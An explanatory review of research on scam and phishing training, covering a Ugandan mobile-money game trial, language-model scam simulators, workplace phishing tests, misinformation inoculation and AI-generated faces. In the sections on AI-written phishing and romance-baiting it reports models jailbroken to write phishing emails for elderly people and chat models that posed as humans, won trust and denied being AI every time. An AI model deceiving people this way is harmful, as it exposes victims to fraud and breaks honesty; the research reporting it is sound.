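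Researchers have had better results with training in which people make decisions and get feedback. Marti DeLiema, Clifford Robb and Stephen Wendel asked Americans to judge a series of emails and websites, some genuine and some from scammers posing as government agencies or retailers, and showed them the clues after each answer. According to *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, people who practised this way were much better at spotting scams than people who had read written tips, and no more suspicious of genuine messages. They also opened fewer suspicious links. The benefit was smaller among people tested more than two weeks later.

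Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tested a game about romance fraud on 4,201 adults. *Harnessing the power of serious games to protect people against romance fraud* (2025) reports that players became better at detecting romance scams than people who read text guidance or unrelated material, and that the effect was still significant after four weeks. Players did not become more suspicious of honest messages.

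Both trials compared practice-based training with written advice on the same kind of fraud, so they are better evidence for practice than a comparison between countries such as Nigeria and Britain. But they measured success by correct answers on a test.

### The Uganda trial

*Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) reports a randomized trial of fraud-awareness training with 27,162 Ugandan users of mobile money, a service for saving and sending money from a basic phone. The researchers grouped users by language, sex and age, then randomly assigned half of each group to the training, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their plans in advance.

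The training was a free audio game called *Beera Mubangule* ("Be Ready"). Players follow Sarah and Robert, a couple with a small business, as they face common scams, such as a request for their PIN, a caller pretending to work for the mobile money provider, or a claim that they have won a prize. Players choose a response under time pressure by pressing a key, then hear what happens. The game took 18 minutes on average.

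Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation that helped run the trial, had interviewed fraud victims before designing the game. They described callers who created urgency, discouraged reflection and kept them from consulting anyone. The game therefore teaches a three-step routine, which IPA's *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud* compares to crossing a street:

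- **Stop:** notice the risk and get off the call.
- **Check:** consult people or sources you trust.
- **Act:** take the appropriate step, such as reporting a fraudster's number.

Take-up was high for a voluntary lesson. Of the roughly 13,600 people in the training group, 10,656 opted in, and 93% of those finished both levels, according to IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud*. More than half played again. Players earned 1,000 Ugandan shillings (27 US cents) for each level, which may have increased participation.

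The main results come from a survey six to nine months later:

| Share of users who reported this | Control group | Training group |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the past six months | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Lost money to fraud in the past six months (women only) | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Shared their phone, SIM card or PIN | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| Checked for unknown SIM cards in their name | 21.2% | 24.9% |
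| Saved with mobile money | 37.0% | 39.9% |

The share of people who fell victim to fraud dropped by 1.4 percentage points overall and by 2.6 points among women, so the drop among men must have been smaller than 1.4 points. Trained users also used mobile money more and were more likely to say it felt safe, so the game does not seem to have scared them off it. This is only indirect evidence about overcaution, since someone can use mobile money more and still hang up on a genuine call from the provider.

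### What fell by 20%?

Bird and Mazer write in their policy brief that trained users lost "20% less money to fraud". The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's summary, *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*, repeats this claim but also describes trained users as 20% less likely to lose money. These are different results. If training mostly prevented small losses, the number of victims could fall by a fifth while the total lost hardly changed.

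The published figures suggest that the number of victims fell by 20%, as the rate fell from 7.1% to 5.7%. Bird and Mazer's projection of a national program's savings equals the number of frauds prevented multiplied by an average loss of $22. It seems to assume that the prevented losses would have been average, instead of using a measured fall in the sums lost.

The loss figures are self-reported. IPA describes the survey outcomes that way, and Bird and Mazer write in the abstract of their 2026 conference paper, *Building critical capabilities against digital deception*, that treated users "report" fewer losses. People who have just practised avoiding scams may be embarrassed to admit that they fell for one, which would exaggerate the effect. Training may also help people recognise that a loss was fraud and make them more willing to mention it, which would hide part of the effect. It is hard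 to know which bias is stronger.

The 1.4 points is probably an intention-to-treat effect, although Bird and Mazer do not specify this in the brief. Their lower projection for a national program, 160,000 frauds prevented a year, equals 1.4% of all 11.4 million users they could reach, even though they expect only 73% to finish the game. If it is an intention-to-treat effect and an invitation alone changes nothing, the effect on people who opted in is 1.4 divided by 0.78, or about 1.8 percentage points.

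Records from Uganda's communications regulator, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show more fraud complaints from trained users. Bird and Mazer put the increase at 67%, but elsewhere in the brief they give a rise of 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%, which is closer to 50%. They don't explain the difference, though the larger figure may count complaints and the smaller one people who complained. On either figure, only about 1% of trained users complained to the regulator. More complaints help the authorities find fraudsters, but they don't confirm that users lost less.

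### Did practice make the difference?

Bird and Mazer attribute the result to "practice, not warnings", because text messages about fraud did not help the people in the control group who received them. The messages raised a combined score for knowledge, attitudes and practices by only 0.026 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and these recipients made no more complaints than people who got nothing. Complaints did rise among trained users who received messages. Bird and Mazer conclude that reminders prompt people to use skills they already have but cannot teach them new ones.

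This comparison is weaker than it sounds. Bird and Mazer say both groups received the same messages, but according to IPA, trained users received seven texts summarising the game and recommending actions, while untrained users received two. Those two encouraged people to check their SIM registration and report complaints. They did not explain how to handle a caller who asks for a PIN, so there was little reason to expect them to prevent losses.

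IPA also writes that everyone in the training group received the texts, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the game alone from that of the game plus reminders. To show that practice matters, the researchers would have needed a third group that heard the same story and advice but made no choices. The results are good evidence that the whole package reduced the number of people reporting a loss, but not that practice was the reason.

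The scams in the game were the familiar calls and messages that Ugandan users already received, and none were made with AI. Like the call-back rule, the routine should still work against a cloned voice. But players did not practice hanging up on what seems to be a crying daughter, which is harder than resisting a stranger who wants a PIN.

### Rehearsing scams with a language model

An audio game has a fixed script, so a player who has finished it knows what will happen on a replay. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play a scammer who responds to whatever the learner says. In 2026, three research teams published tests of training tools that work this way.

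In *ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the learner advises the target of a simulated scam. One model plays a scammer who pretends to be a relative in trouble, and another plays the trusting target. The scammer builds trust, then applies emotional pressure, then asks for money or information. At each stage, the learner answers questions about the scammer's tactics and tells the target what to do. If the advice is good, the target follows it. A third model then gives feedback.

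Hoffman and colleagues randomly assigned 150 American adults to this full version, a version with only the questions, a version with only the advice, or a conversation on an unrelated topic. Scam recognition was 8% higher with the full version than with the unrelated conversation. Recognition of legitimate conversations did not fall significantly, but with fewer than 40 people in a typical group, the researchers could easily have missed a drop.

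*ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with 846 Chinese undergraduates, that found a smaller effect. It compared a simulated scam with official reading material on the same type of fraud. In the simulation, a model with a synthetic voice and an avatar plays one of ten types of scammer, such as a fake police officer or an online lover. The model delays the obvious warning signs and applies more pressure when the student hesitates. Afterwards it explains which tactics it used and where the student's decisions mattered.

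Students who did the simulation scored 0.86 points higher on a test with an average of about 35, a difference of 0.15 SD. The real difference may be smaller, because the group averages that Yuan and colleagues report, 35.06 and 34.73, differ by only 0.33 points, which would be about 0.06 SD and well within chance. This doesn't match the 0.86-point difference, so the paper probably contains a misprint. The effect may be small partly because 92% of the students had already received anti-fraud education. On average, students rated their ability to detect deception at 4.3 out of 5 and the simulation, compared with traditional methods, at 4.5. The Nigerian results suggest that such ratings are weak evidence that the training works.

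The third tool is for older people. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 144 Chinese adults aged 50 and over at a community centre. Everyone read the same material about fraud. One group then chatted with a simulated scammer, a second tried to talk a simulated victim out of a scam, a third read through scam conversations, and the control group did nothing more. In a test, participants chose which of six deceptive tactics appeared in a conversation.

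People who had chatted with the scammer or helped the victim did better than the control group, and the helpers also did better than those who only read the conversations. The second difference is more interesting because the control group had spent less time on the subject. But the differences between groups were gone at a follow-up. The test contained no honest conversations, so it could not measure whether anyone had become too suspicious.

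Unlike the Ugandan game, these tools let people practise against scams run by an AI system, and ImmuniFraug gives the scammer a synthetic voice. The researchers measured learning with tests but did not record how people handled unexpected calls at home. None of the three trials provides evidence on daily behaviour or losses.

### Why might practice outlast tips?

Psychologists have good reasons to expect the effects of practice to last longer than those of reading advice. Hoffman and colleagues draw on research showing that people remember material better when they have to retrieve it, as in a quiz, than when they only read it. Practice may also narrow the gap between knowing advice and following it. To follow the advice "never share your PIN", people have to recognise the situation, interrupt a persuasive caller and find something to say. Rehearsing a call lets them do all of this once beforehand.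 In a simulation, they can also make mistakes without being harmed and get an immediate explanation, which real scams don't provide.

Giving advice may help for a similar reason, since people have to put the argument into their own words. Deng and colleagues cite an AARP field experiment in which people asked to advise others against fraudulent telemarketing became less susceptible to it themselves. The helpers in Deng and colleagues' own trial also did well, which is consistent with that finding.

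The evidence on how long the effects last is more mixed than the theory:

| Trial | Type of training | Latest result | Highest rung with a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues, one lesson | Tips | No effect after six months | Performance in a test |
| Burke and colleagues, with reminder | Repeated tips | Reduced effect three months after the reminder | Performance in a test |
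| Byrne and colleagues | Tips and examples | Better knowledge after four weeks | Knowledge |
| DeLiema, Robb and Wendel | Practice | Reduced effect after two weeks | Performance in a test |
| Ofcom | Practice | Still effective after four weeks | Performance in a test |
| Bird and Mazer | Practice and reminders | Fewer victims after six to nine months | Losses (self-reported) |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Practice | Better scam recognition after training | Performance in a test |
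| Yuan and colleagues | Practice | Slightly better straight after training | Knowledge |
| Deng and colleagues | Practice | No difference between groups at follow-up | Performance in a test |

The effects of practice lasted longest in Uganda, but users there often repeated the game and then received seven reminders. Tips also had longer-lasting effects when Burke and colleagues repeated them. Repetition could therefore explain much of practice's apparent advantage. IPA mentions that a random half of the training group received six extra voice messages. Comparing the two halves would show how much further repetition adds.

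In theory, as Hoffman and colleagues note, practice helps most when the later situation resembles the rehearsal. A person who has practised refusing a fake prize may be no better prepared for a fraudulent trading platform that shows convincing profits for months. The Ugandan losses were also small, at $22 on average, while the average AI-related investment complaint to the FBI involved about $145,000. The Ugandan results don't show that 18 minutes of practice would protect someone from a fraud of that kind.

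The content of the lesson may matter as much as the format. The Nigerian participants learned to recognise fraud and then had to sort genuine messages from false ones. The Ugandan users learned a routine to follow when they were unsure. That routine moves the decision away from the phone call, which could explain how a lesson might reduce losses without making people better at detecting fraud.

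## Does phishing training work, and does it still work when AI writes the messages?

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone trustworthy, such as a bank or an employer, to get a password, a payment or access to a computer. Many employers train their staff to avoid it and test them with harmless imitations. The tests arrive unannounced during the working day, and software records who clicks. Unlike most of the fraud trials above, these records show what people do when they are busy with something else. They come from workplaces rather than homes and measure clicks, not losses, but they cover tens of thousands of people.

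### The UC San Diego Health trial

UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider in California, sent more than 19,500 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten different emails in total. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) used the results to evaluate two common kinds of training.

The first was an online course that all employees had to repeat every year. People who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year ago. There was no untrained group to compare them with, so a benefit that never faded could also explain this result, but such a lasting benefit is unlikely because people's scores on security quizzes fell back within months in earlier studies.

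The second kind was embedded phishing training, in which an employee who clicks a simulated phishing link lands directly on a lesson. The researchers compared four versions of the lesson: a generic static page, a generic interactive exercise, and a version of each adapted to the email. A randomly chosen control group saw only an error page.

On average across the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group and 12.0% of the training groups clicked. The absolute difference, 1.7 percentage points before rounding, is the trial's best-known figure. In relative terms, trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking, after adjustment for factors such as which email they received. UC San Diego's news release, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, gives the reduction as "2%", which readers could take as absolute or relative.

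The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

The 1.7-point effect is an average over everyone assigned to training (an intention-to-treat effect), but embedded training reaches only people who click on a simulated phishing message. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, so in an average month roughly a third of the people in the training groups had already seen a lesson. If the lessons changed nothing for the others, the effect on people who had seen one was about three times as large, or roughly 5 percentage points. For an employer, the average effect across all staff is still 1.7 points.

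### Does finishing the lesson help?

Employees spent less than a minute on the lesson in over three quarters of cases, and in 37% to 51%, depending on the version, they closed the page immediately. They completed 24% of the lessons. Volunteers in one earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on training, which may help explain why laboratory results look better. Most players of the Ugandan audio game finished it, but they had chosen to play and received a small payment.

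Employees who completed an interactive lesson had about 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than employees who received one but did not complete it. This does not show that the lesson helped, because employees chose whether to finish it, and conscientious employees may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to check links before clicking.

Ho and colleagues argue that conscientiousness can't be the whole explanation, because people who completed a static lesson did no better than those who didn't complete it. But completing a static lesson only meant reaching the bottom of a page and pressing a button, while completing an interactive one meant answering every question. The people who completed the interactive lesson may therefore have been more diligent to begin with.

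Comparing the randomized groups can't show whether finishing the lessons helps. On average, 12.0% of people assigned to interactive lessons clicked, compared with 12.1% of people assigned to static ones. So few people finished that a real benefit to them would barely change these averages. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the 19% would apply to everyone else if an employer could persuade them to finish.

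### Why other workplace studies disagree

Phishing simulations remain "a hotly-debated topic" (Dawkins and Haney, 2026, *Beyond the Click*). Much of the disagreement arises because some studies had an untrained group for comparison and others did not.

Other randomized trials have found little benefit. Ho and colleagues describe one by Deanna Caputo and colleagues (2014), which found no significant effect over three rounds of emails. In a 15-month trial of 14,000 employees by Daniele Lain and colleagues (2022), those who got lessons clicked more often than those who did not. Lain's smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a slight improvement. But emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well, so the benefit may have come from the reminder rather than the lesson's content. Yeng and colleagues (2026) primed hospital staff before a simulated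 attack, and fewer of them clicked, but the difference could have been due to chance.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested mandatory training at an American financial technology firm. They randomly assigned employees to video lectures with a quiz, the same lectures plus interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. Of the roughly 12,000 trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained employees.

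The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The trial rules out a large benefit from training, but not a small one. Only 462 people were in the untrained group, so the results are compatible with a reduction in clicks of about 2 percentage points, slightly more than the San Diego effect. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), an earlier poster on the research, stated that interactive training increased the reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. In the full trial, 9.9% of that group reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the untrained group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

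*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging recent result. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short lesson before resuming normal work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

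Compulsory lessons could well work better than ones people can close, but this study can't show it. It had no untrained comparison group, and the emails changed from month to month, with failure rates for individual emails ranging from zero to 36%. If January's emails were more tempting than December's, failures would have fallen even if no one had learned anything.

Tóth and colleagues also report that employees who failed and took the lesson were 70% less likely to fail again. The figure seems to come from the share of people who failed once and never again, which would be high even if nobody learned anything. If every employee had a constant 5.1% chance (the study's average failure rate) of failing each of ten tests, about 78% of those who failed at all would fail only once.

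*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After allowing for those differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing a lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that people may grow bolder when a click has no bad consequences.

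However, everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking. Its findings on lesson design are more useful. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious emails or focused on emotions and mental shortcuts. It grew slightly when the lesson pointed out warning signs in the email. These findings are tentative because each lesson was paired with a particular email, and the emails differed in other ways too.

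| Study | Training | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Lesson after a click, easy to skip | Randomized untrained group | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Rozema and Davis | Compulsory course before the test | Small randomized untrained group | No detectable effect |
| Tóth and colleagues | Compulsory lesson after a failure | Same workforce earlier in the year | Failures down from 8.5% to 4.2% |
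| Hydari and colleagues | Lesson after a click | People who had not clicked, with statistical adjustment | 1.4 to 7.1 points more clicks next time |

The most plausible reading of these studies is that training has an effect of one or two percentage points. All of them use clicks as a main measure, which is incomplete because people who click may still refuse to enter a password on the next page, and those who stop clicking may also be ignoring genuine emails. The next section discusses this second problem.

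### What changes when AI writes the message

Phishing training has traditionally taught people to look for misspelt names and clumsy grammar. Rozema and Davis point out that AI-written messages can lack these flaws. The old advice may now do harm, because people who learned to treat bad grammar as a sign of fraud may trust a message that is well written.

In their trial, they rated each email on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, which considers how many visible warning signs an email contains and how closely it fits the recipient's work. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, which had many warning signs and little relevance, and on 15.0% of the hard ones. AI can make emails harder in both respects by removing errors and making it easy to adapt the content to each recipient. The 8-percentage-point difference is more than four times the benefit of training in San Diego, although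 the scale does not show how much of that difference comes from the absence of errors.

Personalization may matter less than one would expect. In the European study, emails with personal details were only slightly more successful (correlation 0.046). The most successful email imitated a notification from a work-tracking tool and fooled 36% of its recipients, though it went to only two of the 30 groups of employees. Urgency and appeals to authority, two classic warning signs, were not detectably related to success.

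Some industry figures suggest a much larger change. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites reports that 82.6% of analysed phishing emails showed signs of AI use, and that AI-assisted campaigns achieved click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional ones. The 54% is a best case, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. For comparison, the San Diego vacation email, a template from a training company's library, got 31% of its recipients to click.

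*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 volunteers through two seniors' organisations in California and sent each of them one to three AI-written phishing emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link. With so few participants, the true rate for similar people could be between about 6% and 18%.

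The result shows that AI-written emails can deceive older people, but the study included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show whether AI-written ones are more effective. The 12 clicks came from 268 emails, a rate of 4.5%, lower than for most of the emails in San Diego. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. None of them received training beforehand, so the study can't show whether training would have helped. One of the people who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

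The workplace trials also don't show whether training works against AI-written messages. The San Diego trial used a vendor's email templates, and the university records that Hydari and colleagues used end in 2020, before chatbots were widely used. Rozema and Davis leave the question to future research. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) proposes combining automatic detection with personalized training.

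Training might help more with difficult messages, but the evidence is weak. At the financial technology firm, training's effect on clicks was 9 to 10 percentage points better for hard emails than for easy ones. But only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard email, and training seemed to increase clicks on the easy ones, which makes the difference look more like noise.

AI may also make it less useful for employees to report phishing emails, a form of protection that works even if only some of them are vigilant. For 9 of 17 emails at the firm, an employee reported the message before anyone clicked on it, which gives a security team a chance to warn others or remove the email. Reporting works best when thousands of people receive the same message. If AI writes a different message for each person, a report about one may do little to protect the rest. People at home usually have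 no security team to report to.

Ho and colleagues recommend technical protection instead, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. The software checks the site's address, so a convincing email doesn't affect whether it fills in the password. This protects passwords, but it doesn't help someone whom a scammer has persuaded to send money.

### When AI conducts the whole conversation

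In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks building a romantic or platonic relationship online, then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a language model could build the relationship. For a week, 22 participants each texted two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

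The AI got 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, and the human partners got 18% (about four). Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some became suspicious, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which is a reason to doubt tests that tell people in advance to look for an AI.

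The study is good evidence that an AI can maintain a trusted relationship for a week, but weaker evidence that it outperforms a skilled criminal. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular duties. They recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some participants may have found one app more useful. Participants had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and installing an app is a much smaller step than investing savings. Anthropic, which developed one of the models, responded that the study had used an older version and that newer ones undergo more testing against deceptive behaviour (Gross, *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams*), but scammers can choose other models.

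Scam operations already use AI for parts of the work. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of human trafficking. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, typically to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper, and that senior staff took over to extract the money. But about 87% of the staff at one operation worked on the earlier conversations, the part AI could most easily take over.

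Lessons about suspicious messages are poorly suited to romance-baiting fraud, because most of the messages read like ordinary friendly chat. Commercial content filters did not correctly identify any of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. Asking "Are you an AI?" is not a reliable safeguard either, because all three commercial models tested in the role of a human partner denied it every time. Victims can still check an investment platform with the financial regulator before paying, but by then they may have been chatting every day for weeks with the person recommending it.

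## Do people learn to tell fake from real, or only to distrust more?

An employee who stops clicking on phishing emails may have learned to recognise them, or may have stopped trusting email. Both changes look like success in a trial that counts only the fakes people catch. Someone who calls every message a scam would get a perfect score but also dismiss every genuine warning from their bank.

### Sensitivity and suspicion

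Psychologists separate the two changes with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every item looks more or less fake to a person, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for fakes and another for honest items. Fakes look more fake on average, but the two curves overlap. The person calls an item fake if it looks more fake than some threshold.

The calculation needs two numbers. H is the share of fakes that someone calls fake, and F is the share of honest items that they wrongly call fake. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and response bias (c) is the position of the threshold:

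d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A person who guesses has a d′ of 0. c is positive for someone who leans towards calling things genuine and negative for someone who leans towards calling them fake.

Suppose people catch 60% of scams before a course and wrongly flag 20% of honest messages. Their d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1, and their c is 0.29. After the course, they catch 75% of scams but flag 35% of honest messages. Their d′ is 0.67 + 0.39, which is still about 1.1, while c has dropped to −0.14. The organisers could truthfully report that participants catch a quarter more scams, even though participants have only become more suspicious and are no better at telling scams from honest messages.

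The harm from this suspicion depends on how common scams are. In many tests half of the items are fake, but scams are rarer in most people's inboxes. If 2 messages in 100 are scams, 1,000 messages contain 20 scams and 980 honest messages. Before the course, people flag 12 scams and 196 honest messages. Afterwards, they flag 15 scams and 343 honest messages, which is three more scams and 147 more honest messages. About 96% of the messages they now flag are honest. Even an excellent judge, who catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags only 10% of honest messages, would flag 18 scams and 98 honest messages.

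### Scam emails and text messages

Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) tested 106 young adults, mostly students, and 108 people aged 54 to 81 in *Spot the Scam*, a study at the University of California, Los Angeles. Participants judged 24 emails, half of them scams, did one of three randomly assigned activities, and then judged 24 new emails. One group read a list of warning signs, such as misspellings, urgency and requests to click on a link. A second group read the list and practised by clicking on the suspicious parts of three scam emails. The control group looked at the same three emails without any lesson.

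Neither lesson improved sensitivity, the ability to tell scams from honest emails, in either age group. Both made people more suspicious, and the interactive one moved response bias (c) from −0.16 to −0.52. After it, participants caught 81% of the scams, up from 70%, but recognised only 46% of the honest emails, down from 59%. Their overall accuracy stayed at about 64%, yet they became more confident in their answers. Alberts and colleagues suggest that the added caution may protect people, but these participants now rejected more than half of the honest emails.

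Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Can you spot a scam?*, the Kenyan experiment mentioned above. They showed 1,000 people real scam texts and real messages from banks and phone companies. Halfway through, a random half of the participants spent about a minute on five common tips, such as watching for typing errors, unknown senders and shortened links. The tips raised the share of scams that people caught by 8 percentage points but lowered the share of genuine messages they recognised by 7 to 9 points. A small payment for each correct answer made no difference, so the participants were probably already trying.

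The published averages are enough for an approximate d′ in both studies:

| Lesson | Fakes caught | Honest items called fake | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary course | 60% → 75% | 20% → 35% | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| UCLA, interactive lesson (before → after) | 70% → 81% | 41% → 54% | 0.75 → 0.78 |
| Kenya, tips without payment (control → tips) | 69% → 77% | 29% → 38% | 1.05 → 1.04 |

Companies that send genuine messages share some of the blame in Kenya. Two of the four official messages had features that the tips warn about, and the damage was concentrated in those two. Kubilay and colleagues conclude that tips could be clearly beneficial if banks and phone companies stopped writing messages that look like scams. The evidence is thin because it comes from so few messages, but a bank undermines its own advice when it warns customers about links and then texts them one.

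Some lessons do teach people to tell fake from real. In the investment trial by Burke and colleagues, interest in the honest offer fell much less than interest in the frauds. Ofcom's romance fraud game and the practice sessions that DeLiema, Robb and Wendel designed improved detection without making people more suspicious of honest messages.

One possible reason is that participants practised on different material. DeLiema and her colleagues mixed genuine messages with fraudulent ones and gave feedback on both. The UCLA participants practised only on scams, so nothing in the exercise showed them that an honest email can also be urgent or contain a link. People who see only fakes in training may well learn only to expect fakes. No trial has compared the two designs directly on scam messages, so this is a guess, but research on misinformation offers some support for it.

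### Inoculation against misinformation

Psychological inoculation shows people weakened examples of manipulation techniques, in the hope that they will resist real manipulation later. The best-known version is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players try to win followers by spreading misinformation, and learn six techniques for doing so, such as impersonating people, stirring up emotion and inventing conspiracies.

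Early evaluations looked impressive because players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies, which covered *Bad News* and a similar game. Participants had rated headlines on a scale, so the researchers could calculate H and F at every possible threshold and measure sensitivity without assuming a particular one. Where the true and fake headlines were comparable, players rated both as more false and did not get better at telling them apart.

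Results from the same experiment can sound very different depending on the measure reported. A Royal Society news release, carried in Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?*, said that playing the online game *Bad News* for 15 minutes increased resistance to real viral misinformation. In the first experiment of that research, with 1,216 players, the ability to tell fake news from real improved by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero, while suspicion of all news rose by 0.37 SD. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, gives these figures in a summary of past results.

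Supporters of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. They conclude that governments and platforms can use inoculation widely without increasing distrust.

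Another large analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Media literacy training and inoculation made people more likely to call news false but no better at telling false news from true. Paying people for correct answers did improve this ability, without making them more suspicious. This suggests that some people who misjudge news could do better if they tried harder, although payment brought no such improvement with the Kenyan scam messages.

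It is unclear which analysis to believe. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, praises Simchon and colleagues' methods and says their results moved him towards thinking inoculation works. But he points out that all 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes inoculation. If those experiments share a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them does not remove it.

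The choice of headlines has made results hard to interpret before. In the first evaluation of *Bad News*, with about 14,000 players, discrimination between fake and true headlines improved. But the researchers had made up the fake headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported. A general rise in suspicion could lower people's trust in unfamiliar headlines without weakening their belief in news they already knew, and this would look like better discrimination.

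In a second study with a positive result, 1,002 participants in India improved by 0.45 SD at telling real headlines from fake ones. They had all judged one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapping the sets for half of them, and found no significant change in this ability. However, people who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve either, so easier headlines do not readily explain the original result, and its cause is still unknown.

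People who play the game may get better at telling fake from real, but the gain is probably small. In the summary by Seabrooke and colleagues, most of the estimates for players are below 0.2 SD, and many are close to zero. Feedback seems to help a little. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) tested added exercises in which players judged items and learned whether their answers were right. In one experiment with 2,558 people, those who did the exercises improved by 0.06 SD, while those who only played the game did not improve. Suspicion rose in both groups, but less than half as much among those who got feedback.

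### AI-made faces, videos and voices

Without training, people can do worse than guessing at spotting AI-made faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people photographs of real faces and faces made by StyleGAN3, an image generator from 2021. Ordinary participants without training caught only 31% of the fakes. Their d′ was −0.49, which means they called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. One explanation is that the generator produces faces close to the average, which people find familiar and therefore believable.

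Another group first took a five-minute lesson that pointed out typical errors in AI-made faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or a strange hairline, and gave feedback on ten practice faces. These participants caught 51% of the fakes, with a d′ of −0.07. The lesson seems to have improved their sensitivity as well as reducing their tendency to call faces real, though Gray and colleagues recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people randomly. But it only raised their performance to chance. When trained people saw a real and a fake face side by side, they picked out the fake 48% of the time.

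Super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, did better mainly because they started from a higher level. Their d′ was 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it, a gain not significantly different from that of ordinary participants. Trained super-recognizers caught 64% of the fakes. A bank or a police force could employ such people to check identities, but a public program can't give everyone their talent.

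There is little reason to expect even these gains to last. Untrained people did worse in this experiment than in earlier ones that used the older StyleGAN2, which Gray and colleagues attribute to more realistic images. Their lesson teaches people to look for visible errors, so, like the advice to count fingers, it stops working when a generator no longer makes them. General-purpose tools have already got past such errors. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) found that people could not tell images made with ChatGPT and DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, from photographs, even when they knew the face. Viewing conditions in daily life are often worse than in that study, where participants saw the images at a reasonable size and could not view them on a phone.

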